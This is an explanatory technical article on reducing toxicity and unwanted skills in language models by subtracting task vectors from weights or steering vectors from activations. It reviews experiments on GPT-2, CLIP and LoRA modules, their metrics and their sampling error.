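# Subtracting task vectors and subtracting steering vectors to suppress toxicity and unwanted skills

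## What is subtracted, and how success is measured

Task vector negation and negative steering both use subtraction to reduce an unwanted behavior in a trained language model, whether a habit, such as writing abusive text, or an ability, such as writing computer code. In task vector negation, a developer trains a copy of the model to do the unwanted thing, calculates how the copy's weights changed, and changes the original's weights in the opposite direction. In negative steering, the developer leaves the weights alone, finds a direction in the model's internal computations that goes with the unwanted behavior, and subtracts some of that direction from those computations each time the model runs. Either subtraction ruins the model if it is large enough, so every result in this field has to cover both how much the unwanted behavior decreased and what else the model lost.

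### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, which then stay fixed. Llama 2 7B, a model that recurs in this literature, has about seven billion of them. A model's activations are the numbers it computes from its weights for a particular text. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which in Llama 2 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. That vector then passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector h and adds the result back, so that h becomes h + f(h). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because every layer already adds to it, it is a natural place for researchers to add or subtract a vector of their own.

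Fine-tuning continues a trained model's training on a smaller, narrower set of texts, which shifts the weights toward that material. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a form that trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains only a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the fine-tuned matrix is W₀ + BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

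### The task vector

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference that fine-tuning makes:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_pretrained

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights strung into one long list, so τ has as many entries as the model has weights. After a LoRA run, τ is BA for each matrix that has a correction and zero everywhere else. Adding τ to the pretrained weights gives back the fine-tuned model. Negation goes the other way:

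θ_new = θ_pretrained − λτ

To make a model less toxic, a developer first trains a copy to be more toxic, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. The scaling coefficient λ sets how much of that change is subtracted.

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) sets out the usual explanation for why arithmetic on billions of weights can leave a working model, which is that the models share an origin. Two networks that start from different random weights can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, so entry-by-entry arithmetic mixes the weights of unrelated units. A fine-tuned copy keeps its parent's order and tends to stay in the same region of low error, so blends of the two still work. This explanation only covers blends, which lie on the line between the two models. Negation moves past the parent,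 away from the copy, where the theory gives no guarantee, so only experiments can show whether the model still works there.

### The steering vector

To make a steering vector, a developer collects texts that show the behavior and texts that do not, runs the model on both, records the residual stream at one chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (average h over texts with the behavior) − (average h over texts without it)

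Negative steering then replaces h with h − αv at that layer while the model runs. The steering coefficient α sets the strength.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* presents Activation Addition, a method whose detoxification vector comes from only two prompts, "Love" and "Hate", with no averaging. The paper adds love-minus-hate to the residual stream, which is the same as subtracting hate-minus-love, so it counts as negative steering. The user still has to choose the layer, the coefficient and the token positions to edit. Activation Addition edits only some positions, while other methods apply the vector at all of them.

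Neither coefficient measures how much the output changes. A λ of 0.5 moves the weights half as far as fine-tuning moved them, in the opposite direction, and that may change the output a lot or a little. Similarly, *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same α can produce a trait more strongly in one model than in another, and can affect some traits more than others within the same model. Comparing the two methods "at equal strength" therefore requires measuring what each setting does to the output.

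### Another meaning of "task vector"

In what follows, a task vector is always a difference of weights, but research on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a rule from a few examples in its prompt, uses the term for a vector of activations. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) gave models prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and copied the activation vector at the final arrow into a run without the examples. The model still followed the rule, with roughly 80 to 90 percent of its usual accuracy. This vector is a few thousand numbers long and is obtained without fine-tuning. A footnote says the term was borrowed from Ilharco and colleagues. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) introduces both meanings in one paragraph, then uses the term for activations in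 its experiments.

### Practical differences

| | Task vector (θ − λτ) | Steering vector (h − αv) |
|---|---|---|
| Making it | A fine-tuning run on examples of the unwanted behavior | Forward passes over example texts; two prompts can be enough |
| What changes | The weights, once, before anyone uses the model | The activations, on every forward pass |
| What the developer ends up with | A new model of the same size | The old model plus code that edits its activations |
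| Extra cost in use | None | One vector subtraction per edited token |
| Changing the strength | Recompute the weights with a new λ | Change α, even between two requests |
| Access it requires | The weights, and a copy fine-tuned from the same starting model | The activations of the running model |

Fine-tuning takes most of the compute needed to subtract a task vector. *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) reports 6.9 hours on a single A100 graphics processor to make a toxicity task vector for Llama 2 7B. It also calls activation subtraction effective but inefficient, because the subtraction adds work to every forward pass. That seems harsh on arithmetic alone, since 4,096 subtractions per token are negligible next to the billions of multiplications the model already performs. The main difficulty is that the model has to run on software that can modify the residual stream, which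 rules out commercial services that return only text.

Subtracting a task vector changes the model's weights, so every copy of the edited model includes the edit, whereas steering lasts only as long as the operator keeps running the extra code. This difference is smaller than the table suggests, because subtracting the same αv at every position amounts to adding a constant bias term, which can be stored with the model's weights.

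### Tendencies and skills

Ilharco and colleagues distinguish between negating a task vector to reduce an undesirable behavior, such as generating toxic text, and negating one to make a model forget a whole task, such as reading the text in images.

Toxicity is a tendency, measured by how often a model produces toxic text. If an edit reduces abusive outputs from 5 percent to 1 percent, the model can very likely still write abuse, but for most purposes that is fine because the developer wanted less abuse. Writing code is a skill, measured by how good the output is when a user asks for code. A drop in that score is harder to interpret, because the edit may have removed something the model needs in order to program, made it less likely to produce code that it can still write, or damaged it so badly that it fails at everything. Only tests of other abilities can rule out such general damage, and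 even they do not distinguish between the first two explanations.

The two methods may also differ in how they can affect a skill. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill, but *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* expresses doubt that activation edits can. That doubt does not settle whether subtracting a vector can remove an existing skill.

### Measuring toxicity

Researchers use a classifier to score model outputs because a hundred thousand are too many for people to read. The standard classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which scores text from 0 to 1. Jigsaw counts a comment as toxic when it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make others leave the conversation.

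Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) built the usual test around Perspective scores in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from web text, 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective scale, and cut each sentence in half. The model under test receives the first half and writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. GPT-2, given only prompts that Perspective rated harmless, had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48. Both metrics are deliberately based on the most toxic continuations, so they are far higher than the toxicity of a typical output.

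Later papers often report different measurements under the same benchmark's name. The Activation Addition paper reports an average score on 2,000 random prompts, which is 0.127 for its unsteered model. Wang and colleagues report 51.4 percent for unedited Llama 2 7B on the "challenge" subset, about 1,200 prompts that drew highly toxic text from every unedited model Gehman and colleagues tried. Ilharco and colleagues take their headline figure from a different test, 1,000 outputs that all begin with "I don't care if this is controversial". A reader cannot rank these baselines against each other, but can compare the change within one paper.

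RealToxicityPrompts mostly catches open rudeness, while ToxiGen targets toxicity in polite language. For *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them hateful and half harmless, and 98.2 percent contain no slur or profanity. They meant the set for training and testing classifiers, which tended to miss hateful sentences without swearwords and to flag harmless ones that named a minority. Researchers also use it to test generators. For instance, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model statement openings from ToxiGen's prompts and checks whether it continues them in kind. An edit that suppresses only swearing should do well on RealToxicityPrompts and poorly on ToxiGen.

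Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective's scores against their own judgment and agreed with them on 88 percent of 100 web documents but only 80 percent of 100 texts by GPT-2. The scores are thus less reliable on model-generated text, which is what these experiments measure. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study the service. They report that it scores text without its context, flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too readily, and misses implicit hate. Gehman and colleagues read a score as a probability of toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalized the scores on a half-toxic, half-harmless dataset that resembles no real body of text. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of prompts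 labeled toxic fell by 49 percent. Detoxification figures from different years therefore can't be compared unless somebody rescored both with the same version.

That will soon be impossible, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Detoxify is the most common open alternative, and Ilharco and colleagues used it for their main toxicity results. It was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions, so it inherits much of the same definition of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone.

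### Measuring what else broke

Ilharco and colleagues tested gradient ascent, which reverses normal training by adjusting the weights to make toxic examples less likely. Nothing in the method stops it from making all other text less likely too. On GPT-2 Large, it cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 percent to 0.0, but it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, from 16.4 to more than ten billion. A model in that state produces gibberish, which counts as non-toxic. Judging whether an edit worked therefore requires a fluency score as well as a toxicity score.

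Perplexity comes from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a real text. For N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it) )

A model that always split its probability evenly among 16 possible next tokens would have a perplexity of 16. Perplexity is usually measured on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Unedited Llama 2 7B scores 6.10 on it in Wang and colleagues' setup. The Activation Addition paper instead measures what it calls disfluency, which is the perplexity of the steered model's output under a second model. WikiText perplexity doesn't measure the quality of the edited model's own writing, and encyclopedic prose may not reveal damage to conversation or dialect. Disfluency is computed from the model's output, but dull, repetitive text can still get a low perplexity.

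Fluent text can still be wrong, so careful studies add control tasks. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects, with four options each. GSM8K has grade-school math word problems, with 1,319 in the test set, and counts an answer as correct only if the final number matches exactly. In Wang and colleagues' tests, unedited Llama 2 7B scored 41.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25 percent, and 14.6 percent on GSM8K. Such low baselines leave little room for scores to fall, and a drop of a few points on GSM8K can be a large proportional loss.

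Many tendencies, such as flattery, have no classifier of their own, so researchers use another language model to score responses. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini give each response two scores from 0 to 100, one for how strongly it shows the trait and one for coherence, meaning whether it is intelligible. They then compared methods by the strongest trait expression each could reach while average coherence stayed at 75 or above. They were adding traits, but the same rule works for subtraction. Researchers can set a limit on acceptable damage and compare how much behavior each method removes within it. Ilharco and colleagues do this for toxicity, allowing perplexity to rise by at most half a point.

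The choice of limit affects which method performs best, and settings that meet a limit on one set of questions may not meet it on another. When Jin and colleagues chose settings for their own method on ten questions and tested them on ten new ones, coherence on Llama-3.1-8B stayed above 75 for only one of three traits.

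## Subtracting a task vector: the original experiments

Ilharco and colleagues introduced negation in December 2022. They tested it on toxic writing in GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, and on several visual skills in CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. They did not try to make a language model worse at a language skill. In both sets of experiments, the target behavior dropped a lot and performance elsewhere fell only slightly, but the researchers chose λ by a rule that kept this loss small.

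### Toxicity in GPT-2

The toxic training text came from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments from news sites. Several people rated each comment, and its toxicity score is the share of raters who called it toxic. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on comments that scored above 0.8, using ordinary next-token prediction. They subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. Then they had each version of the model continue the same provocative opening 1,000 times, scored the continuations with Detoxify, and measured perplexity on WikiText-103.

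| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Negated task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |

The random vector had the same magnitude as the task vector but pointed in an arbitrary direction. Applying it changed neither toxicity nor perplexity, so the direction of the edit, and not just the disturbance to the weights, caused both the drop in toxicity and the half-point increase in perplexity under negation.

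Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, those that scored below 0.2, is the most obvious alternative. In this test it removed less toxicity than negation and raised perplexity more.

The baselines do not separate toxicity from comment-writing. The training texts are abusive, but they are also short, opinionated and addressed to strangers on a news site, and fine-tuning moves the weights toward all of these traits. Subtracting τ therefore pushes the model away from both abuse and comment-like writing, and the second effect alone would reduce the number of toxic continuations. A steering vector has less of this problem because it is the difference between the model's activations on two sets of texts, so whatever the two sets share cancels out.

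One of Detoxify's models was trained on Civil Comments, the same dataset used to make the task vector. Detoxify therefore isn't an independent measure here either, since the edit and the score may reflect the same criteria for toxic text.

In a second experiment, Ilharco and colleagues ran the edited models on RealToxicityPrompts, using the challenge subset and a random sample of 1,000 other prompts, and scored the outputs with Perspective API. As they increased λ, expected maximum toxicity fell and perplexity rose on both sets of prompts, which shows that the effect is not limited to one opening sentence or to Detoxify's scores. They reported the results as a curve of toxicity against perplexity, so there is no single summary figure.

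Subtracting the vector reduced toxicity less in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, toxic outputs fell from 3.7 to 2.5 percent, a reduction of about a third, compared with five sixths in GPT-2 Large. The reduction in GPT-2 Medium was between the two.

### How the choice of λ shaped the numbers

In the toxicity experiments, Ilharco and colleagues used the largest λ that kept the rise in perplexity within half a point, and GPT-2 Large ended exactly at that limit. The half-point rise reported alongside the sixfold drop in toxicity therefore reflects the limit they chose, not how little negation harms the model. Had they allowed two points, perplexity would probably have risen by nearly that much and toxicity would have fallen further.

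The half point itself is easy to interpret. In terms of the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, it is a rise of

ln(16.9) − ln(16.4) ≈ 0.03

The edited model was slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, giving each correct token a probability about 3 percent lower (geometric average) than before the edit.

The researchers chose λ by perplexity, not toxicity, so they weren't picking the value that happened to give the best toxicity score. The drop from 4.8 to 0.8 percent is a real finding about GPT-2 Large if it is read as the amount of toxicity that negation removed within a fixed limit on damage.

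The comparison with the baselines is less even, because the table compares negation at its tuned strength with fine-tuning at full strength. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments ended at a perplexity of 17.2, which is 0.8 points above the unedited model and over the limit that negation had to meet. A developer could interpolate the fine-tuned model back toward the original weights until its perplexity also reached 16.9. Its toxicity would then probably be somewhat higher than 1.8 percent, so negation might still do better.

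### How large the sampling error is

Each toxicity percentage is a count out of 1,000 random continuations, and a second batch of 1,000 would give a somewhat different count. For two models with toxic shares p₁ and p₂, each measured on n samples, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

In GPT-2 Large, toxic outputs fell from 48 to 8. The difference is 4.0 percentage points with a standard error of 0.73, which puts it about 5.5 standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The size of the improvement is much less certain. Toxic outputs fell by a factor of 6, but the 95 percent interval for that factor runs from about 3 to about 13, because a count of 8 is small and could easily have been 5 or 12.

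The GPT-2 Small result, by contrast, is compatible with either a modest reduction in toxicity or none. Toxic outputs fell from 37 to 25, a difference of 1.2 percentage points with a standard error of 0.77. If the edit had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about one time in eight. If the true difference is 1.2 points, the researchers would have needed around 3,300 continuations from each model for an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

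The claim that negation beats fine-tuning on non-toxic text is based on 8 toxic outputs for negation and 18 for fine-tuning. By the formula above, the difference is just under two standard errors. The formula slightly overstates significance when counts are this low, and an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.07. The evidence favors negation but isn't conclusive.

These calculations cover only the random variation among continuations of one prefix. They leave out how much the result would change with another prefix or another fine-tuning run on the same comments, and either could easily matter more.

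### Making CLIP forget image tasks

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a written label for each possible class and choosing the closest match, so it can attempt a classification task without being trained on it. Ilharco and colleagues used eight such tasks, including classifying car models, satellite images, traffic signs, handwritten digits and types of scene. They made and negated a separate task vector for each. The control task was ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes of everyday objects and animals.

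In the largest model, ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the eight target tasks fell from 64.8 to 19.0 percent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5 to 72.9 percent. In the smaller ViT-B/32, average target accuracy fell from 48.3 to 24.0 percent and ImageNet accuracy from 63.4 to 60.9 percent. As with toxicity, subtraction worked better in larger models.

The small fall on ImageNet was again partly a result of how the researchers chose λ. They took the largest λ at which the model kept at least 95 percent of its control accuracy, which for ViT-L/14 means an ImageNet accuracy of at least 71.7 percent. Because they tried λ only at fixed steps, the average stayed a little above this limit. Sampling error is not a concern, because the drop of 2.6 points amounts to about 1,300 additional mistakes on ImageNet's 50,000 test images.

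The random vector is a better comparison here than in the toxicity test because this time it reduced performance. In ViT-L/14, it lowered ImageNet accuracy to 72.9%, the same level as negation, but lowered accuracy on the target tasks only to 60.9%. At the same ImageNet accuracy, negating the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the random vector. No choice of λ could produce that gap if the task vector's direction carried no information about the task.

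Ilharco and colleagues also tested negation on two abilities that a developer might have practical reasons to suppress: optical character recognition (OCR) and identifying people from their faces. OCR, the reading of text in images, can mislead CLIP when an object carries an unrelated written label. Negation lowered accuracy on both tasks, so the method works on more than ordinary object and scene recognition.

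An average accuracy of 19.0 percent is still far above the 5 percent or so that guessing would give across these eight datasets. The drop also varied widely between datasets. ViT-L/14 fell from 76 percent to about 3 on MNIST (handwritten digits), but only from 68 to 51 on SUN397 (scene photographs).

A model that could no longer tell the ten MNIST digits apart would be right about 10 percent of the time. After negation, the model is right only 3 percent of the time, and it can only score that far below chance if it still distinguishes the digits to some extent. Low accuracy after negation is therefore poor evidence that the underlying ability is gone.

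### When negation works

Across datasets, Ilharco and colleagues found a strong correlation between how much accuracy fine-tuning had added on a task and how much negation removed. Fine-tuning took CLIP to nearly 100 percent on MNIST but only into the low eighties on SUN397. They suggest that when fine-tuning gains little, the task vector is a less clear direction of improvement, so its negation is a less clear direction of deterioration. If fine-tuning taught the model nothing, τ would consist of incidental changes, and subtracting it should do nothing useful.

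They warned from this that negation has more trouble with a behavior the model already shows strongly. Toxicity in GPT-2 was a favorable case. The unedited model produced toxic text 4.8 percent of the time and the fine-tuned copy 57 percent, so fine-tuning had a lot of room to increase it. A model that already programs well would be an unfavorable case, because more training on code would change it comparatively little.

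Whether negation leaves other abilities intact depends on how the task to forget relates to the tasks to keep. Ilharco and colleagues observed that task vectors from different tasks are close to orthogonal, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them is near zero. *Task Vector Bases* (2025) proves that if the cosine between any two task vectors is small and fine-tuning has moved the weights only a short distance, subtracting one task's vector leaves the loss on every other task close to its value in the pretrained model. The theorem covers tasks that have their own task vectors. A general quality such as fluency has no obvious task vector, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to it.

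Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, asked what happens when the tasks are related. They analyzed a transformer with one layer and one attention head. In their setting, each task has a characteristic pattern, a unit vector μ, and an input's label depends on whether more of its tokens equal μ or −μ. The relation between two tasks is the single number

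α = μ₁ · μ₂

which is zero for irrelevant tasks, positive for aligned tasks and negative for contradictory ones. They then considered a model of the form θ_pretrained + τ₁ − λτ₂, which should be good at task 1 and bad at task 2. For irrelevant tasks they proved that subtraction works, with an error on task 1 that grows at most in proportion to λ. For contradictory tasks it works as long as λ is not too large. For aligned tasks, the theorem guarantees success only when the alignment is limited and nobody subtracts τ₂ at all.

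This last condition is easier to understand given that the model in the theorem starts from random weights. It has never learned task 2, so it can be bad at task 2 without forgetting anything. The theorem shows that subtracting τ₂ does little harm to performance on task 1, but not that subtraction removes a skill the model had at the start.

Their first experiment has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones, using datasets in which color predicted the answer to varying degrees. In task 1, 95 percent of odd digits were red and 95 percent of even digits were green. The contradictory version of task 2 reversed the colors, so only 5 percent of odd digits were red. Subtracting the second vector at full strength left accuracy at 94.2 percent on task 1 and 5.0 percent on task 2. A model that had learned only the color rule from task 1 would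 score 95 percent and 5 percent, so the low score on task 2 need not reflect forgetting. In the other two versions, accuracy on task 2 was also about what τ₁ should produce without any subtraction. The best edit scored 50.3 percent where color carried no information and 90.5 percent where 90 percent of odd digits were red.

For their language experiment, they first fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice* together, so that it had something to forget. Then they subtracted a task vector made from the first Harry Potter book alone. They measured how well the model could still reproduce each book with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that the model's text and the original share. At λ = 1, the score fell by 37 percent on the first Harry Potter book, 35 percent on the second and 15 percent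 on *Pride and Prejudice*. With a LoRA task vector, the scores fell by 36, 24 and 14 percent.

Subtracting the task vector reduced the model's performance on the second Harry Potter book almost as much as on the first, at least with full fine-tuning, even though the second book wasn't used to make the vector. This spillover is useful for reducing toxicity, since a vector trained on one kind of abuse may also reduce related kinds, but it is a serious obstacle to removing one skill while keeping similar ones. Part of the loss is probably general damage to the model, because performance also fell on a novel from 1813 that has little in common with either Harry Potter book.

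### Why gradient ascent did so badly

Gradient ascent looks like the same idea as negation, and for the first step it is. Let L be the loss on toxic text and η the step size. Fine-tuning by gradient descent moves the weights by −η∇L at each step, so the negated task vector is the sum of the reversed steps:

−τ = η · Σ ∇L(θₖ), where the θₖ lie on the path toward the toxic model

Gradient ascent moves the weights by +η∇L at each step, so its total change is

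θ_ascent − θ_pretrained = η · Σ ∇L(φₖ), where the φₖ lie on the path away from toxic text

Both paths start at the pretrained model, and the first terms of the two sums are therefore identical. After that, the gradients come from different places. (Practical optimizers rescale the steps, but the comparison still holds roughly.)

Fine-tuning on toxic text lowers a loss that cannot go below zero, and its steps tend to shrink as the model fits the text, whereas gradient ascent raises a loss that has no upper limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains that the loss on a token is −log p, which grows without limit as the token's probability p approaches zero. Training can always increase it further by lowering the score of the unwanted token or raising the scores of all the others, and neither preserves sensible text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that when language models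 were trained this way, forgetting improved very briefly and then deteriorated, general usefulness fell to zero, and the models produced gibberish. The model's output can drift away from the original at a constant rate per step, so the damage depends on when training stops.

The pattern was similar in CLIP. Gradient ascent reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy to 3.9 percent on the target tasks, about chance, and to 16.3 percent on ImageNet.

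Negation avoids this because τ has a fixed length and λ scales it. A developer can give gradient ascent the same control by moving only part of the way toward the ruined model:

θ_new = θ_pretrained + λ(θ_ascent − θ_pretrained)

Ilharco and colleagues tried this on the image tasks and found a better trade-off between target and control accuracy than negation gave. This result, reported in an appendix, changes how to interpret the main tables. On those tasks, gradient ascent failed because it moved the weights too far, and its direction was at least as good as the one negation used.

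The two sums above suggest why. Gradient ascent takes its gradients on the far side of the pretrained model, away from the unwanted behavior, where the edited model ends up. Negation uses gradients from the opposite side and assumes that they still apply. The difference should matter most for a behavior that the model already shows strongly, because fine-tuning then changes the model little, while ascent changes it more and more as it proceeds. Ilharco and colleagues recommended scaled gradient ascent for those cases. Their evidence comes from images, so the same interpolation in GPT-2 might still have produced a worse trade-off than negation did.

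### The method's standing in 2026

By 2026 negation was a well-established operation, but specialists seldom used it in its original form. Song and Zheng list it with addition and scaling as a basic way to edit a model, but note that the standard formulation often gives unstable results for negation. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), a survey of methods for removing particular knowledge or behavior from a trained model, places task vectors among the methods that act directly on weights. Lizzo and Heck call gradient ascent "notoriously unstable at scale", which is consistent with what happened to GPT-2.

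Much of the newer work still subtracts a vector but constructs it differently. *MAAT* (2026) subtracts only the half of a LoRA update's internal dimensions that score highest for the material to forget, then trains the model further to repair damage from the edit. *CATA* (2026) handles a series of removal requests in models that process images and text. It builds a negated task vector for each request, keeps only the largest entries, and combines the vectors in a way meant to prevent conflicts. *Unmerge* (2026) learns a forget vector from the change that ordinary fine-tuning has already made, so it doesn't need a separate fine-tuned copy.

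Researchers refined the method because results from a single plain vector vary. According to *SAGE* (2026), they are sensitive to the fine-tuning configuration, the scaling and the choice among candidate vectors, so a good result from one run may not recur in the next. *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning* (2024) had found that fine-tuning and negating alone did not remove all harmful knowledge from a large language model.

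*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that simply adding task vectors improved models more reliably than TIES-Merging, a refinement that drops small entries and resolves sign conflicts between the vectors. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, every combination of six or more task vectors beat the base model.

In detoxification, the original test conditions have stayed in use longer than the original method. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) still includes GPT-2 Medium among its models and measures toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts and fluency by perplexity on WikiText. It treats DETOX and EigenShift as the state of the art and does not include plain negation as a baseline.

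## What else a subtracted task vector damages, and how the damage is reduced

A toxic task vector contains abuse and the style of online comments, but also some English grammar and some knowledge of the subjects people argue about on news sites. Subtracting the vector removes part of all this from the model. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* about modules they trained to give toxic or false answers. Writing a convincing falsehood takes fluent language and a coherent story, so a module that produces falsehoods also contains abilities worth keeping.

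### Where the damage comes from

Most of a transformer's weights sit in matrices that multiply an activation vector x. Negation changes the result of that multiplication from Wx to

(W − λτ)x = Wx − λτx

where τ is the part of the task vector that belongs to this matrix. A control text keeps its old output only if τx is zero. That is unlikely, because, as *Unmerge* explains, each step of gradient descent adds to every row of the matrix a multiple of the activation that the matrix received. The rows of τ are therefore roughly combinations of the activations that the toxic training text produced, and the edit alters the output for any text with similar activations.

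Suppose an activation has only two components, one for general English and one for abuse. An abusive sentence has activation (3, 1) and a harmless one has (3, 0). A training step on the abusive sentence adds a multiple of (3, 1) to a row of a weight matrix. Subtracting that multiple changes the row's output by 3·3 + 1·1 = 10 units on the abusive sentence and by 3·3 + 1·0 = 9 units on the harmless one. Real training separates the two better, because the updates from thousands of steps partly cancel in directions where the model already predicts well, but some overlap remains. For an image classifier, *Unmerge* reports the overlap between the main activation directions for five kinds of tree and those for all other classes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers and still 0.4 to 0.6 near the output.

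Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, state the corresponding condition for a whole network. For small edits, subtracting a task vector leaves another task alone if

τ · ∇f(x) = 0

for every input x of that other task, where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to its weights. They prove that this holds when the two tasks rely on separate internal features, and note that real tasks often share features.

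The other cause of damage is that negation produces weights that no training process has reached. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the GPT-2 Large toxicity experiment in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*. Adding the whole toxic task vector raised perplexity from 16.44 to 16.46, while subtracting half of it raised perplexity to 16.94. If only the distance from the original weights mattered, subtracting half the vector would have raised perplexity less than adding all of it. Training on toxic comments had kept the model with the added vector good at predicting English, but no training had done this for the model with the subtracted vector.

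*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) measured how much one task vector in CLIP disturbs the predictions that another controls. The disturbance was small close to the pretrained weights and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. Raising λ to a large value therefore increases the damage more than proportionally.

### Negating a LoRA module

Training fewer numbers might leave less room for unrelated changes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with LoRA, whose weight change is the product BA. The obvious way to negate a LoRA module is to flip the sign of every number in it, but that does nothing. Take a module of rank one for a 2 × 2 matrix:

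B = (2, 1) as a column, A = (3, −1) as a row

For the input x = (1, 1), Ax is 3 − 1 = 2, and the module adds BAx = (4, 2) to the output. Flipping the signs of both A and B changes Ax to −2, and multiplying that by −B gives (4, 2) again. Flipping only B makes the module add (−4, −2), which is the negation. Similarly, the scaling coefficient should be applied to only one factor, because halving both divides the change by four.

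Zhang and colleagues tested the mistaken version, and it produced toxic text 34.3 percent of the time, the same rate as the toxic module. They also negated another type of module, (IA)³, which multiplies some of the model's activations by learned numbers that start at 1. A multiplier l represents a change of l − 1, so its negation is 2 − l, and a multiplier of 1.2 becomes 0.8. Flipping the signs of the multipliers instead raised perplexity to 844 at full strength and to three billion at one-tenth strength, where the multipliers were close to zero and removed most of the signal.

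For the main experiment, they trained each type of module on 32,464 toxic comments from Civil Comments. They kept the original test and chose λ under the same half-point limit on the increase in perplexity.

| GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 5.8% | 16.44 |
| Full fine-tuning on toxic comments | 50.2% | 16.46 |
| LoRA on toxic comments | 34.3% | 17.00 |
| (IA)³ on toxic comments | 20.5% | 17.33 |
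| Negated full fine-tuning, λ = 0.5 | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| Negated LoRA, λ = 1 | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| Negated (IA)³, λ = 0.6 | 0.9% | 16.92 |

The negated LoRA module left one toxic output in a thousand, against 20 for negated full fine-tuning, and did less damage. That gap is about four standard errors, so it is not sampling noise, but it could partly reflect the particular training runs. The table has only one module of each type, and Ilharco and colleagues had reached 8 in a thousand with full fine-tuning. However, the search for λ stopped at 1, before the LoRA module reached the perplexity limit, so a stronger subtraction might have stayed within that limit.

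Zhang and colleagues suggest that LoRA does less harm because it changes far fewer parameters. The toxic LoRA module also apparently contained little of GPT-2's general ability in English, at least for encyclopedic prose. If it had contained much, subtracting it should have done more harm than adding it. In the table, at the same strength, adding the module raised perplexity by 0.56 and subtracting it raised perplexity by only 0.23, the reverse of the pattern for full fine-tuning.

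The subtracted vector may still have contained the style of online comments. Zhang and colleagues print two sample continuations from the unedited model and two from the edited one. One of the unedited model's samples is an angry forum post, while the edited model's samples discuss an art festival and the structure of a story. This is weak evidence, but it fits the suspicion that negation moves a model away from comment-writing as well as from abuse.

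Zhang and colleagues then tried the method on Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA that a LoRA module had taught to follow instructions. They had ChatGPT write an instruction for each of many toxic comments, which gave 26,792 pairs of an instruction and a toxic reply. They continued training the Alpaca module θ₁ on these pairs to get θ_toxic, and subtracted the difference:

θ_new = θ₁ − λ(θ_toxic − θ₁), with λ = 0.4

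This starting point helps with the problem of mixed content because the module could already follow instructions. The extra training had little of that skill to add, so the difference should contain less of it than a vector made from the raw language model would.

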